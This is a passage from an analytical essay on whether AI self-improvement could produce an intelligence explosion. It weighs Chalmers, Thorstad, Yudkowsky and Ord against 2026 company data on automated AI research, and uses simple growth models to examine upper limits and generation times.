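Even if the loop becomes strong enough, it might improve only the skills it depends on. Machines could become extremely good at making programs faster without improving much at anything else, which would be an explosion in Chalmers's capacity G with little effect on H. The explosion might also be short. If a training process has two stages that cost the same, and AI makes one of them cheaper but can't improve the other, the total cost can never fall below half its original level. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts", in which progress is rapid until the part that machines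 can't improve makes up most of the cost.

### What AI companies report

Nearly all the direct evidence comes from companies that sell AI. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, describes this evidence as "patchy, voluntary releases of information" and says that it isn't good enough to measure or forecast the automation of AI research. The paper adds that an intelligence explosion may be hard to detect or rule out in advance.

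OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". Under human direction, the intern can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher several days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says the company next aims to build an automated AI researcher, and Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* gives March 2028 as the target.

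*OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* (Jungco, 2026) reports that by mid-August, OpenAI's researchers were running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. This figure measures how much the agents worked, not what they achieved. Even if every agent-workday were as good as a person's, research wouldn't become four times as fast. In the example with a human share of 0.3, adding 3.1 units of machine labour to the original one raises output to only 2.1 times its original level. OpenAI doesn't claim to have achieved full recursive self-improvement, and says it does "not yet know how to safely get all the way" there (Fortune, 2026).

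Anthropic's R&D Automation Index comes closer to measuring the human share. According to Tadepalli, the company divided its work on developing models into 378 categories, weighted each by the staff time spent on it, and rated how far AI had automated it. Anthropic reports that Claude "led" 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. However, Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings and has published only totals, so outsiders can't check which tasks the totals cover. Claude also leads this work under human supervision, so the tasks it leads may still need a person. People may also spend very little time on some of the tasks they lead. The index doesn't give the share of work that cannot go ahead without people, which the formula requires.

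Claims about productivity are harder still to interpret. Anthropic's fourfold figure comes from the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the company's report on its tests of the model, and is based on staff self-reports. Technical workers in a 2026 METR survey reported gains of between 1.4 and 2 times. But in a 2025 METR experiment, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. The tools have improved a great deal since then, but the experiment is still a good reason to distrust surveys.

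Even an accurate productivity figure wouldn't tell us how much faster AI itself improves. Anthropic estimated that doubling the overall rate of progress would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it observes. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, disputes this. It interprets the estimate to mean that researchers would have to work about 40 times faster, but its author guesses that five times faster would be enough.

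A small disagreement about bottlenecks can produce the large gap between 40 and 5. If σ is 0.5 and everything except labour stays the same, a 40-fold speed-up in labour doubles progress when labour's share of research is 51%, and a fivefold speed-up doubles it when the share is 62.5%. Nobody has measured the share precisely enough to distinguish the two. But with either share, a true fourfold speed-up in labour would make progress 1.6 to 1.9 times as fast, so if Anthropic's staff are right about their own productivity, the effect on AI progress should be fairly easy to see.

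The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has already become a bottleneck as Claude generates more code, which Anthropic describes as a case of Amdahl's law. According to figures Cunningham and colleagues cite, the number of lines of code each Anthropic engineer adds per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Staff reported a gain of only about half that, and even this was probably an overestimate. But machines may also learn to review code, so this bottleneck may not last.

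Deciding what to research is more likely to remain partly human work, but the evidence is mixed. In a comparison by Anthropic that Cunningham and colleagues describe, Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for the Claude models of 2025. According to system cards, models generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours to optimise a program, but often fail at complex debugging. Whitfill and Wu mention that AlphaEvolve found changes that shortened the training of language models by 1%. AI did improve AI in this case, but the gain was small and the problem was one where a computer could measure the result.

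## How an upper limit would change an intelligence explosion

Even if machines took over AI research completely and each one built a machine better than itself, there wouldn't necessarily be an intelligence explosion. Suppose the first machine has an intelligence of 1 on an agreed scale, and its successors reach 1.1, 1.15, 1.175 and 1.1875. If this continues forever, with each gain half the one before, every machine is more intelligent than its maker, but intelligence never passes 1.2. Good's argument implies that an ultraintelligent machine could design a better one, but not how much better, so it doesn't justify his claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

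Having no upper limit doesn't guarantee an explosion either. Suppose intelligence starts at 1 and rises by 0.1 in the first generation, 0.1/2 in the second, 0.1/3 in the third, and so on. The total gain eventually exceeds any given number, but intelligence takes 12,367 generations to reach 2, which is almost 25,000 years at two years per generation.

### The proportionality thesis

Chalmers's proportionality thesis is meant to close this gap. If it is true, a machine that is 10% more intelligent than its maker can design something 10% more intelligent than anything its maker could design, and the gains never shrink.

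McDermott objected that a series of ever smaller increases reaches a limit. Chalmers replied that his definitions exclude such a series, because each machine in his sequence has to exceed its maker by at least a fixed amount, δ. This answers the logical objection, but leaves open whether anyone will ever build such a sequence of machines. Chalmers agrees that his argument may depend largely on the proportionality thesis, and regrets that none of his commentators focused on it.

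The thesis doesn't have to be true of all possible systems, or for ever. Chalmers needs it only for one type of system that people can build, and only for enough generations to reach AI++. It doesn't even have to be exactly true. In the table, the first generation gains 10%, and each later percentage gain is a fixed share of the one before:

| Each gain as a share of the one before | Level that intelligence approaches (start = 1) |
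|---|---|
| 50% | 1.2 |
| 90% | 2.7 |
| 97% | 26 |
| 98% | 131 |
| 99% | 17,000 |
| 100% | no limit |

If AI++ means 100 times human intelligence, gains that shrink by 2% per generation reach it, but gains that shrink by 3% fall far short. Even at 2%, it takes 144 generations, compared with 49 if gains don't shrink. A critic therefore has to say how fast returns will diminish, not just that they will, and nobody can measure the returns to AI research to within one percentage point.

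Chalmers uses the term "structural obstacle" for anything that would prevent intelligence from amplifying itself, and he discusses three: intelligence may have an upper limit near the human level, people may be unable to build anything above that level, and returns may diminish. He thinks diminishing returns are perhaps the most serious obstacle, but he expects a 10% gain in the relevant abilities to lead to breakthroughs that improve the next generation by more than 10%. His evidence is that the difference in design ability between Turing and an average person seems fairly small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing important.

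He also considers the possibility that self-improvement gets stuck at a design that every small change makes worse, even though better designs exist. He thinks this less likely because a design can change in an enormous number of ways, and some of them are probably improvements. Designers can also switch to a very different design, as engineers did when they built jet engines, which no series of small changes to a propeller could have produced.

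### Thorstad's case against sustained growth

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence exists and that machines may approach the human level, but disputes that self-improving machines will then quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He considers this an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence. In one of Bostrom's models, for example, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold by 17.9 months, and becomes infinite at 18 months.

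Thorstad objects that Chalmers's Turing example is a single observation from the earliest days of computing, when easy discoveries were still available, so it can't show that returns stay high through many rounds of self-improvement. He also objects that Chalmers confuses intelligence with design ability, since some of Turing's contemporaries were presumably more intelligent than Turing but couldn't have designed a computer. It is also unclear whether Turing's computers could design anything at all. These criticisms seem right, and without the example Chalmers has little evidence for the proportionality thesis.

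Thorstad also gives evidence that ideas get harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs, and in the 2000s to less than one. Chip makers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip, but the productivity of their research fell by a factor of 18 between 1971 and 2014. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the most gullible fish bite first. The remaining fish are harder to catch, even for a better angler, so replacing human researchers with machines doesn't remove the problem.

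Bottlenecks and physical constraints would slow growth further. By Amdahl's law, if a tenth of a program's work stays at the old speed, the whole program can become at most ten times as fast. Better hardware also needs mines, factories and power stations, and Thorstad doubts anyone can make all of these thousands of times more efficient overnight.

His last argument is that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, about 33 million times as many, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and the search for oil.

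Thorstad warns against extrapolating rapid growth, citing world population, which also grew faster than exponentially for a time. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a curve to its growth that reached infinity in 2026. The world now has a little over eight billion people, and in 2019 the United Nations projected that the population would level off at about 11 billion by 2100.

### What past returns suggest

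The figures on chips can also support the opposite conclusion. Yudkowsky (2013) discussed much of the same evidence eleven years before Thorstad's paper. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, he points out that chip designers improved their chips for decades while their own brains stayed the same. If the designers had been programs running on those chips, they would have got faster too, as in Solomonoff's speed explosion.

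If the number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years, it doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014. Research productivity fell 18-fold over that period, so keeping up the pace took 18 times as much research effort by the end, or about four doublings. Roughly, then, the number of transistors doubled five times for each doubling of research effort. If research effort had grown as fast as the number of transistors, it would have grown much faster than the problem got harder, and progress would have accelerated. In Jones's equation too, growth can explode even though ideas get harder to find. Thorstad's pond analogy therefore doesn't rule out an explosion if each discovery adds enough research effort.

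The calculation leaves out factories, and more transistors don't mean proportionately better researchers. Yudkowsky himself doesn't think this scenario matters much in practice, because he expects machines to gain more from better algorithms than from speed. The linear gains that Thorstad cites aren't decisive either, because they can look exponential on another scale, such as the odds of winning at chess. An explosion depends on how much more research a better machine can do, which neither transistor counts nor Elo points measure.

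Yudkowsky calls this quantity the return on cognitive reinvestment and explains it by analogy with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases more neutrons, which may split other atoms. The reaction dies out if k, the average number of new neutrons that one neutron leads to, is below 1, and grows exponentially if k is above 1. In Fermi's reactor k was 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes.

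The reaction grew this slowly only because 0.6% of the neutrons came out after a delay, and without those delayed neutrons k would have been just below 1. If k had been 1.0006 for the prompt neutrons alone, their number would have doubled every tenth of a second. So the speed of a chain reaction depends on how long each round takes as well as on k.

Yudkowsky describes three possible futures for AI, which correspond to different values of k:

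- In an "intelligence fizzle", k is below 1. Machines need exponentially more computing for each further gain, so the return on an amount of work w is only log(w). If w is 1,000, the return is 6.908 (using natural logarithms), and reinvesting it raises the return only to 6.915.
- In an "intelligence combustion", k is slightly above 1, as it seems to be in the world economy. Growth speeds up gradually as machines take over more of the work.
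- In an "intelligence explosion", k is well above 1 and each round is short. A machine rewrites its own software, or gets hold of more computers, without having to wait for new chip factories.

His main evidence against a fizzle comes from human evolution. If each step up in intelligence had been much harder than the last, later steps should have taken far longer. But the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* didn't take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*.

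The size of the human brain supports the same conclusion. If a mutation lets a brain do the same thinking with less energy, and more thinking would bring hardly any further benefit, evolution should favor a smaller brain and use the saved energy elsewhere, such as in the immune system. Our ancestors' brains instead grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, so Yudkowsky infers that extra thinking was still useful enough to justify the considerable energy it required.

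This makes sharply diminishing returns on the way up to human intelligence unlikely, but it is much weaker evidence about the range above it. Yudkowsky sees no reason why the difficulty should jump just past the human level, and that is a fair point. But returns that shrink by a few per cent per generation would be enough to prevent AI++, and the fossil record isn't precise enough to rule them out. Yudkowsky also allows that selection for intelligence may have strengthened over time, which would have hidden some of the growing difficulty.

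Yudkowsky predicted that machines improving themselves without outside help would either stop improving or improve very rapidly, and that few would improve slowly and steadily. The systems of 2026 don't test this prediction, because people still do part of the research.

Some of the disagreement is about what counts as an explosion. *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, by Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel (2011), counts a rise to between 100 and 1,000 times the human level, even if it takes a century. A thousandfold rise in a century is a doubling every ten years, or about 7% growth a year. Thorstad's arguments against infinite growth within months hardly affect this claim.

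Loosemore and Goertzel also reply to a list of possible bottlenecks. They expect governments and companies to pay whatever is necessary once a human-level machine exists. They concede that some experiments, like a pregnancy, may take a fixed time however many workers are added. But a more intelligent experimenter might find a faster method, such as testing tiny samples instead of waiting for a large silicon crystal to grow. Loosemore admits that nobody can tell in advance how often this will work, so the reply weakens the bottleneck objection without removing it.

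Thorstad is right that nobody has shown that explosive growth can continue through many orders of magnitude. But most of his reasons imply only that growth will slow at some point, which hardly anyone denies. The important question is how much happens before then, and in his own example of a bottleneck, the program still becomes ten times as fast.

### Why a high limit hardly changes the date

A simple model shows how an upper limit affects explosive growth. Let A be a machine's capability, with a value of 1 at the start, and let K be the upper limit. Suppose that A grows at the rate

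A² × (1 − A/K)

With the first factor alone, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The first takes 0.5 units of time, the next 0.25, and A becomes infinite at time 1. The factor in brackets, which represents the limit, is close to 1 while A is small and falls to zero as A approaches K. Ord suggests modelling limits in this general way, by subtracting a term that is negligible at first and eventually cancels the growth.

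The time that A takes to reach half the limit is

1 − 2/K + ln(K − 1)/K

The table compares this with growth at the rate A × (1 − A/K), which would be exponential without the limit:

| Upper limit K | Time to reach K/2 with faster-than-exponential growth | Time to reach K/2 with exponential growth |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.02 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 1.03 | 4.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.00 | 13.8 |

In the middle column, raising the limit 100,000-fold hardly changes the date of the explosion. Most of the time passes while A is still close to 1, where even a limit of 10 has little effect, and the remaining growth happens almost at once. If one unit of time is ten years, the explosion comes after about ten years whether the limit is ten times the starting level or a million times.

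This weakens the objection that intelligence has an upper limit. If human intelligence is 1 and AI++ begins at 100, a limit of 10 prevents AI++, but people would still face machines far more intelligent than themselves, just as suddenly and at about the same time. A limit prevents the explosion only if it is very close to the starting level. In this model, growth slows from the outset if the limit, K, is below 1.5. At K = 1.2, growth begins at a sixth of the speed it would have without a limit and keeps slowing.

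The result depends on growth being faster than exponential. With exponential growth, a higher limit takes noticeably longer to reach, as the last column shows.

### Where growth might stop

Hutter's bound on intelligence is only one of the limits an explosion might meet. Ord lists several, and most of them are lower:

- Intelligence itself has limits. Even a perfect reasoner would have to do experiments, could lose a game that is stacked against it, and might be unable to predict chaotic systems.
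- Resources are finite. Our solar system has only one of the galaxy's 200 billion stars, and expanding to the others would be slow.
- The best possible silicon chip may be far worse than the best computer that physics allows.
- The best possible neural network may likewise make poor use of its computing power compared with some other kind of program.
- The available training data leave out a lot.
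- The process may stall even earlier because of weaknesses in the AI that started it.

Ord observes that people who discuss intelligence explosions sometimes tacitly assume that an explosion would continue to the first of these limits, and so picture the result as all-knowing or perfectly rational. An explosion that stopped at a lower limit might produce something much less impressive, and two explosions might stop at different levels. But some of the lower limits may be temporary. A machine that has reached the limits of silicon can look for a better material, so growth might level off and then resume.

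### Why the generation time matters

The model with A² treats improvement as continuous, so every tiny gain immediately speeds up the next, but a real machine can't help with research until someone has finished building it. Ord shows that this makes an infinite rise much harder to achieve. If every generation takes at least a month, at most twelve fit into a year. Each adds a finite amount, however large, so the total at the end of the year is finite.

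Capability can become infinite by a certain date only if infinitely many generations fit in before it. The generation times therefore have to shrink towards zero fast enough that their total is finite. Halving each time is fast enough, as in the speed explosion, but times of 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on add up to more than any finite number. If the times do shrink fast enough, even small gains such as 0.1, a half of 0.1, a third of 0.1 and so on would be enough for a singularity, because their total has no limit.

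Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Developing the next technology for printing chips takes decades, and finding a better way to train a model takes months. An AI can rewrite a model's surrounding instructions and tools in seconds, but this improves only a small part of the system, so the gains soon run out unless the model itself improves. This seems a strong argument against a literal singularity.

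An upper limit is a much weaker argument against an explosion. Suppose each generation takes one unit of time and raises capability from A to A + A². Starting from 1, capability goes to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. It passes half of a limit of 10 in the second generation, half of a limit of 100 in the fourth, and half of a limit of a million in the fifth. Getting halfway to a limit 100,000 times higher therefore takes only two and a half times as long.

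Ord thinks it more plausible that each generation multiplies capability by a constant factor and that the generation time falls to some minimum. He then expects growth to pass through these phases:

- At first, people do all the research, and capability grows exponentially.
- As machines take over, the generation time falls, and growth becomes faster than exponential.
- Once the generation time reaches its minimum, growth is exponential again, but much faster than before.
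- Finally, capability approaches an upper limit and levels off.

For example, suppose each generation doubles capability, the first takes twelve months, and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. With no minimum time per generation, infinitely many generations would fit into ten years. If each generation must take at least a month, growth reaches that pace after 24 generations, a little over nine years from the start, and nine more generations fit into the rest of the ten years. Capability would then have doubled 33 times, to almost nine billion times its starting level, unless it reached an upper limit first.

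Research could cause trouble even if it stopped accelerating. Ord points out that if machines made it only ten times as fast and it stayed at that speed, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress.

### Whether progress is levelling off

Neither of the two main measures of general progress in AI shows clear signs of an upper limit. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, the best score rose by 16.5 points in 21 months, from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 142.3 for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024. It later rose by 17 points in 13 months, from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Epoch AI dates the speed-up to the spring of 2024 and estimates the trend since September 2024 at 14 points a year. The pace has been fairly steady since then, so the index doesn't show a runaway acceleration either.

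METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, rose even more steeply. In the January 2026 table, it was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5, about six doublings in 29 months. METR later estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which it evaluated in March 2026. A correction that month lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%, too little to change the trend.

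But the horizon can't show what happened next. As Ord notes, the longest tasks in METR's test take people 16 hours, and METR considers estimates beyond that unreliable. If the published values stopped rising at about 16 hours, it could be because the test has no longer tasks.

Improvements can also get harder to find while progress stays steady. If research inputs have roughly tripled each year, as Cunningham and colleagues estimated, each further 14 points on the index has taken about three times as much research as the last. Thorstad describes a similar pattern in chips, where companies kept up the pace only by putting in more and more effort. If the inputs stopped growing and machines didn't make up the difference, progress could slow even if the upper limit were still far away.

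### Why early data cannot reveal the limit

Growth that starts out exponential and later levels off follows an S-shaped curve, whose early part is almost indistinguishable from an exponential. In the simplest version, capability A grows at the rate A × (1 − A/K), where K is the limit. The proportional growth rate is 1% below its original value when A reaches 1% of the limit, and 10% below when A reaches 10%. Even halfway to the limit, A is only one doubling behind where exponential growth would have taken it. If capability initially doubles every four months, a forecaster who assumed endless exponential growth would have predicted that halfway point only four months too early.

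Measurements of AI are not precise enough to detect such a small difference reliably. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5, for example, spans more than three doublings. Combining results from many models makes the trend more certain, but a few disappointing models could still explain a lag of one doubling.

Faster-than-exponential growth gives even less warning of a limit. In the model with A², capability at time 0.5 is 1.77 if the limit is 10, 1.97 if it is 100, and 2.00 if it is a million. Someone who measured it then with an error of 5% couldn't tell a limit of 100 from a limit of a million. The percentage growth rate also keeps rising until A reaches half the limit, so nobody could see it fall until the explosion was nearly over. If the limit is 100, A takes 1.03 units of time to get from 1 to 50, and only another 0.03 to get from 50 to 90.

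A slowdown wouldn't prove that a limit is near. Ord shows that whether growth reaches infinity depends on the whole curve, so a period of slow growth can be followed by much faster growth. Rising growth rates wouldn't prove that a singularity is coming, either. If some measure of intelligence grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after, and the pattern continued, the measure would outgrow every exponential but still be finite on every date.

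We could learn more from a good theory of the process than from the curve alone. Fermi had calculated that his reactor would become self-sustaining between the 56th and 57th layers of uranium, and he controlled it with neutron-absorbing rods. Yudkowsky points out that someone who knew only the past neutron counts and extrapolated from them could have caused a disaster. AI researchers have no comparable theory of how hard it is to improve intelligence. Ord suggests that governments could require leading AI companies to report their generation times. These figures would show whether the loop is getting shorter, which a singularity requires and capability scores can't show, but they wouldn't reveal where the upper limit is.
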